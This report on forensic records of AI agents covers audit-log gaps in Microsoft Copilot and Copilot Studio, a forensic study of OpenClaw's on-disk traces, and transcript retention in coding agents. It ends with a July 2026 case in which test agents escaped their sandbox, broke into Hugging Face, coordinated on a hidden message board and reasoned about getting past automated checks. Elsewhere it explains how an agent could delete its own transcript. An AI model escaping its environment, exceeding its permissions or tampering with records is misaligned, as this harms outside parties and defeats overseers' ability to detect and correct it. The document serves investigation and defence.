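With the log entries that E3 customers now get by default, Commerce could have looked for the intruders' reads itself, without waiting for Microsoft to decide what to share. The intruders first reached its data on June 6, 2023, and Microsoft told Commerce 17 days later, well within even the old retention period.

Group mailboxes, which teams share, still do not log MailItemsAccessed, and customers cannot add it, according to Microsoft. Exchange Online can log the opening of attachments as a separate event, but this is off by default. If a company stores its mail in several regions, the log for a shared mailbox omits what users from other regions do there. Administrators can also exempt particular accounts from mailbox auditing. MailItemsAccessed covers only mail, so it cannot show, for example, which files Microsoft's Copilot assistant has read.

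Microsoft did not automatically add the new event to mailboxes whose logging settings an administrator had already customized. NVISO reports that in past incidents it often found the whole audit log turned off, although the log is supposed to have been on by default since 2019. An investigator therefore has to check each mailbox's settings before treating an empty search as evidence.

The new default does less to help customers notice a misbehaving agent. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because an unfamiliar application was reading mail. A company that has approved an agent to read mail would expect to see the agent's application in the log every day. If the agent opened messages unrelated to its task, only the number or choice of messages would look unusual, and someone would have to be checking for that to notice.

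In its 2024 report, the Cyber Safety Review Board went further than Microsoft had, calling on cloud providers to stop charging extra for detailed security logs. It recommended that providers log all access to customers' business data, including their own access, give customers those logs for free, and keep them for at least six months. Microsoft's standard mailbox log now roughly meets that recommendation for E3 customers, but AWS's defaults and charges for S3 do not.

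## Microsoft 365 Copilot: file reads missing from the audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, can use any document its user is allowed to open. Microsoft records this document use in Purview Audit, where it also records mailbox reads, as a separate event called CopilotInteraction. In 2025 a researcher found that some of these entries omitted files Copilot had used, even though logging was on.

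### What a Copilot entry contains

As of February 2026, Microsoft's documentation describes an audit log entry that gives the user, the time and the program where the conversation took place. The entry also lists the files, emails and other resources Copilot accessed to produce its answer. For each resource, it can include an identifier, a web address, a sensitivity label, whether Copilot read, created or modified the resource, and whether the attempt succeeded. Other fields identify the AI model and show whether Copilot searched the web. If the user was talking to a custom agent, the entry includes the agent's name and version, so an investigator can tell the agent's reads from the user's own.

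The entry includes identifiers for the prompt and the answer, but not the text of the conversation. Microsoft stores the text separately, and its page on Copilot Studio explains how customers can set the text's retention period to zero days.

A read through Copilot also does not create the FileAccessed entry that appears when a person opens a file. An investigator who searches a document's history only for FileAccessed will therefore miss every read through Copilot, even when the log is working properly. Microsoft's security product Defender does not catch these reads either, because it monitors the agents that customers build or install but not Copilot itself (Scalzi, 2026, *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*).

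The standard license includes audit log entries for Copilot, which need no setup if auditing is on. But *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) notes that auditing is off by default for Microsoft's small-business licenses. For AI applications from other companies, customers pay per entry, and Microsoft keeps the entries for 180 days.

### The flaw Korman reported

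Zack Korman, who works at the security training company Pistachio, was testing a feature that relied on the audit log. On July 4, 2025, he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without the access appearing in the log. He then found he could make this happen on demand. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, his account of the flaw for Pistachio, stresses that it could also happen by chance, so ordinary users had probably left gaps in their employers' logs without knowing it.

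Accounts differ slightly on what the log contained. Korman calls it empty, while heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an event without the file's name. The log probably still showed that the user had talked to Copilot. That would help an investigator very little, because a request that needs no file, such as translating a sentence, would leave a similar entry.

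Copilot can only use what is available to the person logged in, so the flaw did not give users access to files they were not allowed to open. The main risk was from insiders, or from intruders using an insider's account. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an AI-generated incident summary, nevertheless refers to "unauthorized access". Neither that summary nor AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes a case of someone using the flaw to hide a read. This is weak evidence that nobody did, since a successful attempt would have left no record of the file.

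Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft the day he found it. By July 10, Copilot's behavior had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still showed that the company was trying to reproduce the flaw. On August 2, Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on August 17 and that he could publish from August 18. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical".

Microsoft declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a flaw. It first told Korman that it issues CVEs when "customers need to take action to stay protected", and that this fix would reach them automatically. Korman replied that this was not Microsoft's policy. As heise online notes, Microsoft had promised in 2024 to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install. Microsoft then said the flaw was not critical. Korman accepts that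 this matches the written policy but disagrees with the policy.

In a call on August 14, Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers. Its reasoning makes sense for the software, which customers did not have to update, but not for their records. A hospital that relied on the log to show who had seen patient files needed to know that the log was incomplete for some period.

That period may have been long, because Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had described the same problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year before the fix. Korman learned of this only after reporting the problem himself.

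### Reads through an index

An AI assistant that answers questions about a company's documents often searches an index of text copied from the files in advance. It can send that text to the model without opening the original file, so the storage system has no read to log. A record then exists only if the assistant's own software logs which passages it used. If that software logs only the references displayed with an answer, the record will omit any uncited text that influenced the answer.

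This may be what went wrong in Copilot. Briefly's *Microsoft mum about M365 Copilot on-demand security bypass*, a digest of an article in The Register, notes that Copilot uses a semantic index, which finds text by meaning, and suggests that the affected requests may not have triggered the access checks. That is an inference, and none of these accounts includes an explanation from Microsoft of the cause. They do document that files were missing from the log, and that Microsoft rated the problem and changed Copilot's behavior. When Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot after the fix, the log entry listed the files Copilot had reviewed.

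The same gap could appear in any system with an index. Suppose a company keeps 40,000 documents in S3 and has turned on CloudTrail data events. An indexing program reads every document overnight, and CloudTrail records 40,000 reads under its identity. The next day, an agent retrieves passages from 200 of the documents through the index. CloudTrail has no entry for the agent, although it would almost certainly have recorded the agent opening those files directly. An investigator would need a log from the index showing the agent's identity and the documents returned for each search.

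Such a log also has to cover text that the agent retrieved but did not use. Customers can connect agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio to a monitoring service called Application Insights. According to Sayali-MSFT (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, this service does not show intermediate searches or discarded sources. If an agent looked through ten contracts and quoted one, an investigator might be unable to identify the other nine from this record.

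More complete entries also carry a legal risk. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that an opponent in a lawsuit could demand every file Copilot consulted, arguing that it might be relevant.

### Missing entries in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Changes to those agents' settings correspond to management events and, according to Microsoft's documentation, are logged by default for all customers.

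Researchers at the monitoring company Datadog checked this by experiment, as Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes. They created an agent, changed its authentication and logging settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes, the log contained only the agent's creation and a general entry for calls to the service. They waited 24 hours in case other entries were late, then compared the log with Microsoft's list of documented events. Four kinds of action were missing:

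| Action | August–September 2025 | October 2025 | November 2025–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an agent's authentication | Not logged | Logged | Logged occasionally or not at all |
| Changing its Application Insights logging | Not logged | Logged | Logged occasionally or not at all |
| Sharing it with other users | Not logged | Logged | Logged |
| Publishing it | Not logged | Logged | Logged |

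Someone with editing rights could therefore have exposed an agent's data to outsiders without the log showing the change. Datadog reported the gaps on September 2, 2025. Microsoft reproduced them, rated them "important" and restored the entries by October 5. Datadog had also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft replied that its logging was working as intended and changed the documentation instead.

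On November 13, Datadog found two of the four events missing again. Microsoft prepared another fix for January 2026, after which one of the two appeared some of the time. On March 2, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. When Datadog published its findings on March 10, logging of the two events was still unreliable in its tests.

Some of these entries may exist under the wrong name. In *Copilot Studio Auditing*, a February 2026 post on Microsoft's community forum, the user sachinajjaplar (2026) reported that changing an agent's authentication had produced an entry for changing its icon. This could explain some of the later failures, but not Datadog's first test, in which no further entries appeared. Microsoft's list, as of May 2026, also gives the event for Application Insights a shorter name than Datadog's report does. An investigator should therefore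 start with all changes to the agent rather than search only for the documented name.

Other omissions are deliberate or at least documented. Copilot Studio cannot record audit events for users without a Microsoft 365 license, and it excludes some of the channels people use to reach an agent. A separate stream of monitoring data covers only sessions where the user has logged in, and Microsoft says it omits agents with names longer than 42 characters. Microsoft's *MC1169075* (2025) announced that the main admin center would begin logging the management of Copilot agents in late October 2025, so the center's log cannot show who deployed or changed an agent there before then.

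### What a later fix cannot recover

Microsoft's fixes applied only to new log entries. They did not add the missing file names to earlier Copilot entries or reconstruct the changes that Datadog had made to its agent in August. Most of the incomplete Copilot entries are now gone, because the standard retention period is 180 days. The last ones from before the Copilot fix expired in February 2026, unless the customer had exported them or paid for longer retention.

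Other records can sometimes supply some of the missing information. Microsoft also stores Copilot conversations in users' mailboxes for compliance. If an organization kept those records, an investigator could compare a stored summary with the documents it might have come from. For Copilot Studio, Datadog Security Labs suggests searching for logins and general activity during the affected weeks. This would show who used the tool, but not what they changed.

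An investigator who does not know that the log has a gap will put too much trust in an empty search. Suppose there was an even chance that someone had read a certain file through Copilot in June 2025. If the investigator assumed that the log captured 99% of such reads, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 1%. If the log actually missed 20% of them, the probability would be about 17%. Nobody has published the share of reads that the log missed, and without a notice from Microsoft, most customers had no reason to doubt the log.

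### Testing a log with known reads

An organization can estimate how many file reads its audit log misses by making known reads and checking how many appear in the log. It could create harmless files, each containing a made-up fact found nowhere else, and ask Copilot for those facts from a test account. A correct answer shows that Copilot used the file's content, whether it opened the file or took the text from an index.

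The tester should write down the time of each request and, as Bertram advises, include in the prompt a marker that nobody else would type. The audit entry will not contain the prompt's text, but the marker helps identify the conversation where Microsoft stores that text. After at least a day, the tester should search for CopilotInteraction entries from the test account and count how many of the files appear in them. Counting the entries instead could mislead, because one entry can list several files, and in Copilot Studio one action can create several entries.

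If every read appears, the result still leaves some uncertainty. When a log misses a share m of reads at random, the chance that n test reads all appear is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit on m:

m ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 100 successful reads, the organization can be fairly confident that the log misses no more than 3% of reads. With 30, that limit is about 10%.

But Copilot's omissions depended on the request, so 100 reads made in the same way could all have appeared in the log while another kind of request left no record. A test should therefore vary the wording, program, file type and storage location, and include any custom agents employees use. It should also repeat each combination, because an event that Copilot Studio logs half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single test but only a 3% chance of passing five in a row.

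Organizations can automate most of this, but many existing scripts will soon need rewriting. Redmond (2026) reports in *Microsoft to Retire Search-UnifiedAuditLog Cmdlet in 2027* that the command administrators use to search the log will stop working on October 15, 2027. Its replacement runs searches as background jobs.

A test also shows only whether the log was working that day. Datadog confirmed on October 15, 2025 that all four Copilot Studio events were working, but two were missing again 29 days later. Microsoft can change a cloud service without telling customers, as it did when it changed Copilot's behavior in July 2025. An organization that tests weekly and keeps the dated results could later check whether its log was recording reads around the time of an incident.

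## Effects on the agent's own machine: a forensic study of OpenClaw

An agent can read a file, edit a script, delete a directory or rewrite its own memory without contacting another company's system. Better logging defaults at AWS or Microsoft would therefore not help an investigator find these actions. The model's provider is the only outsider that may learn of them. If the model runs in the cloud, the harness sends it the result of each tool call, including the text of any file the agent opens. But if the agent writes a script that reads 500 files and prints only "done", the provider receives only the script and that word. If the model runs on the same machine as the agent, no provider receives anything.

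That leaves the files the harness writes and the traces the operating system keeps. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the harness's files. They believe theirs is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

### How the study worked

The forensic study covers OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers or on rented servers. Users message it through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and it can run commands, control a browser, send email and edit files. It runs around the clock and can carry out scheduled tasks with nobody present.

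Gruber and Hilgert studied OpenClaw version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine running Debian 13, a version of Linux. They read the source code to learn where the program might store data. Then they performed a series of actions, such as installing the agent, sending it text and voice messages, adding calendar events and having it start subagents, which are temporary helpers for parts of a task. They made a full copy of the disk, called an image, before the first action and after each one.

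A script compared each image with the previous one and listed the files that had appeared, disappeared or changed in name, content or timestamp. The researchers filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had sent. Investigators have used this method on ordinary software for years. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) applied it to programs that run language models locally on Windows 11 and Ubuntu.

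Comparing disk images taken before and after an action shows only its net effect. If an agent creates a file and deletes it before the second image is taken, the file may not appear in either image. Reading a file changes at most a timestamp. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine the computer's working memory or network traffic, or test how long the traces last.

### What OpenClaw left on disk

Nearly all of OpenClaw's data was in a hidden folder named .openclaw in the user's home directory. The most useful files were the session transcripts, which had two entries for each tool call. One gave the tool's name and arguments, and the other gave the output, the time and whether the call had failed. So if the agent read a file, the transcript contained the text it saw.

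The folder also contained the agent's current settings and several earlier versions of them, its login credentials for other services, its memory notes, files that users had sent it, and the history of its scheduled tasks. OpenClaw kept a separate runtime log in /tmp/openclaw and deleted it after 24 hours, a period fixed in the code. When a session was deleted, OpenClaw kept the transcript but renamed the file and removed it from the index, so an investigator who searched only the index would have missed it.

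Gruber and Hilgert sorted these traces into five groups, which they call planes:

| Plane | What it covers | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the agent thinks | Reasoning text in the transcript |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent is and could do | Settings, personality files, credentials |
| Knowledge and recall | What the agent knows | Memory notes, user profile, search index |
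| Communication and I/O | How information reaches and leaves the agent | Messages, attachments, channel settings |
| Actions and effects | What the agent did | Tool calls and results, scheduled-task history |

The OpenClaw researchers compared their five planes with published lists of traces from two other systems: ChatGPT's phone app and AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents. Every AI-related trace fit into one of the planes, but two lists make for a weak test, and they call it preliminary. The planes for reasoning and actions were almost empty in both systems. This is unsurprising for the ChatGPT app, because it does not run tools on the phone. AutoGen's agents do act, but the framework had dropped its runtime logging, and the researchers who examined it had not considered reasoning or structured records of actions as evidence. OpenClaw's transcripts are detailed because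 of how it was designed, so investigators cannot expect the same from every agent.

Changes to an agent's memory are harder to trace than its commands. The transcript may contain a memory file's earlier text if the agent read or edited the file through its tools, but not if the user changed it in a text editor. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, makes the general point that an auditor can inspect a memory's current content but not how it got there, unless the system stored its origin.

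### Why the same request can leave different traces

OpenClaw behaved differently between runs even when Gruber and Hilgert repeated their experiments with everything they could control held fixed. When they asked for a reminder, the agent might create a scheduled task or edit HEARTBEAT.md, a file listing things it should check periodically. They attribute the variation to the model choosing its output partly at random, to slight differences in the text it works from as memory and other files change, and to outside services returning different answers at different times. Settings files, credential stores and folder layouts stayed the same across runs, but the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and memory notes varied.

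This weakens a common forensic argument. With ordinary software, an investigator can repeat an action in a laboratory, find that it always creates a certain file, and treat the file's absence as evidence that the action never happened. Suppose tests showed that an agent creates a scheduled task for half of all reminder requests. If the investigator started with a 50% chance that someone had requested a reminder, finding no scheduled task would lower it only to 33%. Checking HEARTBEAT.md as well would help, but the agent might have set the reminder in a third way.

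*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites nondeterminism as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. Nondeterminism seriously limits attempts to explain why an agent acted or to infer its actions from leftover files. It is much less of a limit on establishing what the agent did from a complete transcript, because the harness records whichever tool the model chooses.

Explaining why the agent took an action is harder. Gruber and Hilgert suggest tracing each action back through the transcript to a user's message, a memory, a scheduled task or the agent's own reasoning. The investigator can then classify the action as directly instructed, interpreted from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent or indeterminate. The transcript's labels can mislead, because messages marked as coming from the user in a subagent's transcript come from the agent that started the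 subagent.

The reasoning text is also incomplete. Providers of leading models often return a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, and models frequently leave out of their reasoning things that influenced their answers. OpenClaw did not store the exact text the model received before each decision, so an investigator has to approximate it from files that may have changed since.

### What the operating system records by default

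If the transcript is missing, an investigator might start with file timestamps. Linux stores a last-access time for each file but, by default, does not update it at every read. According to the *mount(8)* manual page, the default since Linux 2.6.30 is a setting called relatime. Under this setting, a read updates the access time only if the file has changed since the last recorded access or, as Red Hat's *Relatime Drive Access Optimization* explains, if that access was more than a day ago. Administrators can also turn off access-time updates.

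Suppose a backup program reads a credentials file every hour, and the file's access timestamp moves about once a day. An agent's read would move the timestamp only if it came after a day had passed since the last move but before the next backup. The chance of that is at most about 4%, so an unmoved timestamp barely changes the odds that the agent read the file. A moved timestamp would not show what read the file.

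Access times are much better for ruling out reads of files that few programs touch. If the recorded access is from 9:00 on March 3, then nobody read the file after 9:00 on March 4, because a later read would have updated the timestamp. This assumes that relatime was on and that no program directly changed the timestamp.

Shell history is of limited use for reconstructing what an agent did. Bash, the usual Linux command shell, keeps the last 500 commands by default, according to GNU's *Bash History Facilities*, and an older GNU manual explains that it saves them when an interactive shell exits. A harness usually starts a non-interactive shell to run a single command, so the agent's commands would probably never reach the history file. If the agent opens a file with the harness's own reading tool, it does not use the shell at all.

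Linux also has an audit system that can record when a program opens a file for reading, if an administrator has written a rule for that file or a directory containing it. The Linux manual's *auditctl(8)* page says these rules leave out the individual reads and writes that follow, because those would overwhelm the logs. An entry therefore shows that a program opened the file with permission to read it, but not how much it read.

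On many systems, though, a default rule makes every new program skip auditing, to avoid a small loss of speed. To have a record of an incident, an administrator has to remove that rule and add others beforehand. The audit system can still discard entries when they arrive faster than it can save them, but it counts the ones it loses. That count is valuable to an investigator because few of the cloud logs described earlier include any measure of what is missing.

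Windows can record each program that starts, as event 4688, if an administrator has turned on process auditing. Recording the text of the command requires a separate setting, which Microsoft leaves unconfigured by default. Without that setting, the log might show that Python started but not which script it ran. Turning it on also puts any password typed into a command into the log in plain text. Neither setting covers file reads, which Windows records as event 4663 only if an administrator turns on file-system auditing and marks the files or folders to watch.

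### An agent reads a credentials file and deletes its script

Suppose a coding agent works directly on a Debian 13 machine with default settings. It opens a file of cloud credentials, writes a short script in /tmp, and runs it to search a project folder for copies of the keys. The script prints "3 matches", and the agent deletes the script. No file in the project has changed, and the agent has sent nothing to an outside service except in its exchanges with its model.

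| What the investigator wants to know | With the transcript | Without the transcript | Container destroyed, no outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the credentials? | Yes, with the time and the contents | Perhaps a newer access time, with no name attached | No trace, unless the file was stored outside the container |
| What did the script do? | Its full text | Probably unrecoverable | Probably unrecoverable |
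| Did the script run? | Yes, with its output | Only if auditing was on | Only if the host machine was auditing it |
| Did the agent delete it? | Yes, with the command | Only if auditing was on | Only if the host machine was auditing it |

Even the transcript is incomplete. It contains the credentials because the agent opened that file through a tool, but the script opened the project files itself. The investigator would have the script's text and the words "3 matches", but no list of the files it read. Running the script again might give a different answer if the project had since changed.

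Without the transcript, the script's text is probably gone. Investigators can sometimes recover a deleted file from a disk, because its contents often remain until something overwrites them. But according to *Issues to be aware of for trixie*, the release notes for Debian 13, /tmp is now kept in memory by default. Files there vanish at a reboot, and new installations also delete any that have gone unused for 10 days. An investigator who arrives before a reboot can copy the memory and search it for fragments of the script. On such a machine, shutting down first to copy the disk would erase those fragments, along with OpenClaw's runtime log, which is also in /tmp.

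Many operators run agents in containers, isolated environments they can discard after a task. Destroying the container removes its files and their timestamps, and the transcript too if the harness stored it inside. Remnants may stay on the host's disk for a while, but nobody can count on finding them. Data in hosted sandboxes can be equally short-lived. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says that saved snapshots of its agent sandboxes last only as long as the sandbox's set lifetime.

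Two outside records might remain. The model's provider received the credentials, the script and its output, and may have kept them. If somebody later uses the stolen keys, the service that accepts them may log that use. But the log entry would show only that someone had the key, so the investigator would still have to work out whether the key came from the agent.

### How long coding agents keep their transcripts

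Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days by default, but sessions that a user started or last continued in Anthropic's Claude Desktop or Cowork apps have no age limit unless a user or an organization's settings impose one. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, also keeps sessions for 30 days, according to Google's *Session management*. When it deletes a session, it also deletes the associated tool outputs and activity logs, so the investigator has no second copy.

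Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, seems to keep its transcripts longer. As of April 2026, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* listed a setting that limits the size of the history file by dropping its oldest entries, but none that deletes transcripts by age. It also listed a limit on how much of each tool's output Codex stores, so a long result may be incomplete. *Codex CLI Rollout Files* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that a user can run Codex without saving a session file. If a file is saved, its name includes part of an identifier that OpenAI's servers assigned, which might help an investigator ask OpenAI for the matching records.

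OpenClaw has changed since the study. By September 2026, it stored transcripts in a database instead of separate text files, according to OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention*, so an investigator following the study's file list would look in the wrong place for recent sessions. After 30 days without activity, OpenClaw archives ordinary conversations but deletes sessions from scheduled tasks and subagents. Some scheduled tasks run in isolated sessions, which OpenClaw deletes after 24 hours, though it keeps a brief run history for seven days. An investigator would need the scheduled-task and subagent sessions to judge how much the agent did on its own, because in them it acted without a person's immediate request.

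| Agent | Default retention of local transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 30 days; no age limit for Claude Desktop and Cowork sessions |
| Gemini CLI | 30 days |
| Codex | No age limit listed as of April 2026 |
| OpenClaw | Conversations archived after 30 days; isolated scheduled sessions deleted after 24 hours |

Many users do not know about these limits. In July 2026, dev.ua's *Claude Code users complain that their chat history is mysteriously disappearing* relayed a report from The Register about people who had lost transcripts without warning. It also reported that the deletion runs whenever Claude Code starts. A laptop unused for three months may therefore still have its transcripts, but opening Claude Code to look for them could delete them, so an investigator should copy the disk first.

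Transcripts cost little to store. The programmer Simon Willison had 379 MB of them in October 2025 and changed one setting to postpone their deletion by 274 years (Willison, 2025). At AWS's rate for storing logs, keeping them would cost less than one cent a month. Secrecy is a better reason than storage cost for deleting transcripts so soon. The transcript in the example above contains working cloud credentials in plain text, which anyone who steals it can use. Anthropic recommends a shorter retention period to reduce this exposure, but that would also leave investigators with less evidence.

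### Records the agent can change

An agent usually runs under its user's account, and the harness stores the transcript in that user's home directory. So unless the operator has restricted the agent further, it has permission to edit or delete the transcript, which is the most complete record of its actions.

Gruber and Hilgert suggest checking for tampering by comparing the transcript with OpenClaw's runtime log, which separately records the start and end of each tool call. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone altered the transcript. This could catch a careless edit, but in the version they studied the log lasted only 24 hours. An agent with access to the transcript could probably write to the log as well, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that both are accurate.

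The Linux audit log is harder for an agent to change, because only an administrator can write to it. Administrators can also lock the audit rules so that changing them requires a restart. In the credentials example, suitable rules could record that a program opened the file and that Python ran, but not the script's text or output. To keep that detail where the agent cannot reach it, an operator must set the harness to copy each transcript entry to another machine as the agent works.

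## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: what each party's records held

Copying transcripts off an agent's machine protects them from the agent, but someone still has to read them. In July 2026, OpenAI had transcripts of its agents breaking into Hugging Face, but it didn't connect them to the break-in until a week after the break-in ended.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards so the test would measure their full ability, and they were not supposed to reach the internet. Some reached it through an internal server that supplied their software packages. They also posted messages on this server to share findings and divide up work. Between July 11 and July 13, while looking for ways to pass the test, they broke into parts of Hugging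 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for its site and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and 700 in the attack. About 95% ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

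### What Hugging Face could work out alone

Hugging Face had no transcripts of the agents' activity. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company noticed the intrusion by correlating security alerts. It then used AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and work out the sequence, the credentials involved and the real damage. It could tell that autonomous agents were responsible, but not whose they were. It suggested that they ran on either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In fact, most ran on a model available only inside OpenAI.

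The company published a fuller timeline on July 27. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds its daily totals up to 17,613 actions, which Hugging Face grouped into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily figures:

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up remote control |
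| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

The agents took 4,914 actions, or 28% of the total, in the first two days. They did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until July 11, so those systems could not have recorded the earlier work. Hugging Face recovered the actions mainly from logs that the agents had left on a third-party sandbox, a rented computing environment that they had hijacked and used as a base. It then matched the actions to its own platform logs.

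Hugging Face had the sandbox logs partly by luck. If the agents had worked from a machine that kept no records, Hugging Face would have had only its platform logs and would have known little about the preparations. The sandbox logs also came from the agents' own activity, so by themselves they were not much more independent than a transcript. Matching them against the platform logs helps, because a command that left an entry in both has two sources. But neither set would include an action that the agents launched from somewhere else and the platform did not log. In July, Hugging Face called its data "the full attacker action log" without estimating what might be missing.

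Action logs are also poor evidence of motive. Hugging Face reported that its analysis separated genuine damage from "decoy activity", which implies that the intruder tried to mislead the company's defenders. In the transcripts, however, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from people. Some of the apparent decoys may instead have been hundreds of agents repeating each other's experiments.

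### How the companies found the connection

OpenAI, by contrast, had the transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and its package server contained the message board. But its monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work rather than research tests like this one. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

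On July 17, after reading the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym but at first saw no link to Hugging Face. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an account on an outside storage service. OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that they had already been revoked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

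Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It also told OpenAI that, while investigating, it had found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.

The credentials were the weakest of these matches because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public, where another intruder could have found them too. OpenAI wrote only that this match made it possible that the two companies' records described the same incident. The hostname of an internal OpenAI server was much less likely to appear by coincidence in the evidence of a break-in at another company. Together with the shared storage account, it left little doubt that the incident was the same.

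The discovery was possible only because OpenAI preserved the files in the storage account before removing them from public view. Cleaning up after an intrusion can easily destroy evidence. For example, Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines, which removes an intruder's files and any local traces that nobody has copied.

However, the companies' cleanup was incomplete. Kane's *public evidence of the openai huggingface ai attack* reports that a public archive of dataset settings, which has since gone offline, held copies of files the agents had used. A follow-up, *further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack*, reports that the researchers also found exposed keys and worked with Hugging Face to remove them.

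### Comparing the records

| Who | Main records | Best evidence of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs from the hijacked sandbox, its own platform logs | What the agents did to its systems, and when | Could not identify the model or its operator |
| OpenAI | Transcripts, storage from its package server, security alerts | Which agent acted, and why | Did not connect them to the victim until July 20 |
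| METR and Redwood Research | Transcripts and message-board entries supplied by OpenAI | How the agents reasoned and cooperated | Limited to the data and dates that OpenAI provided |

For the main steps of the attack, the chronologies published by OpenAI and by the outside investigators agree closely. All times are in UTC:

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finds working Hugging Face credentials, July 10 | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
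| Hugging Face server first discloses internal data, July 11 | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| Agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server, July 11 | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

The two accounts are not fully independent, since OpenAI supplied Wijk and colleagues with the transcripts and commented on their drafts. The accounts also differ on details. Wijk and colleagues describe the agent finding two working credentials on July 10, while OpenAI counts 14.

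The two accounts differ more on when the main message board began. OpenAI dates the first entry to 16:01 on July 8, and Wijk and colleagues date the first message to about 23:00. Both are probably right. The agents wrote messages as folder names on the package server, and the server's records show when an agent first created such a folder. According to the transcript, that agent was only testing what the server allowed. About seven hours later, it found that other agents could read the names and posted a request for help. An investigator with only the server's records could easily have mistaken the test for a message.

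Hugging Face's evidence on the hijacked sandbox seems to go back further than OpenAI's. Dubach dates the first recovered command with full administrator rights on an outside sandbox to 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI's chronology lists agents first running code on the hijacked sandbox at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator rights there at 11:34. If these refer to the same machine, OpenAI's account starts about four and a half hours late. The earlier time would fit OpenAI's own finding that an agent posted instructions at 03:32 for breaking into the sandbox.

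### Measuring what the transcripts captured

Investigators can seldom measure how complete a log is, because they have nothing to compare it with. In this case they had two records of the same activity, the message board and the agents' transcripts. Each message should correspond to an action in some agent's transcript, so Wijk and colleagues sampled messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them.

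At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators identified the writers of only three. OpenAI searched again more thoroughly and found six. It then took a larger sample, with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated the true figure at roughly 30%.

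Three out of 15 messages is 20%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 48%. Even so, it suggested that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI's larger sample narrows the interval to between 20% and 30%, without allowing for missed matches. Searching for known signs of the attack had therefore left out most of the evidence about it.

OpenAI then supplied every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the board's location on the server. These 1,196 transcripts brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the board. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to send to each other, and the rest included more than 60,000 ordinary messages. The investigators identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489 of them, or 77%. The others were incomplete or corrupted.

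With the larger set of transcripts, they sampled another 100 messages from July 7 to 13. The version of the report published by Redwood Research breaks the results down as follows:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a container reset had erased the action | 2 |
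| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for no known reason | 1 |
| Found the agent whose script probably sent the message, but not when | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

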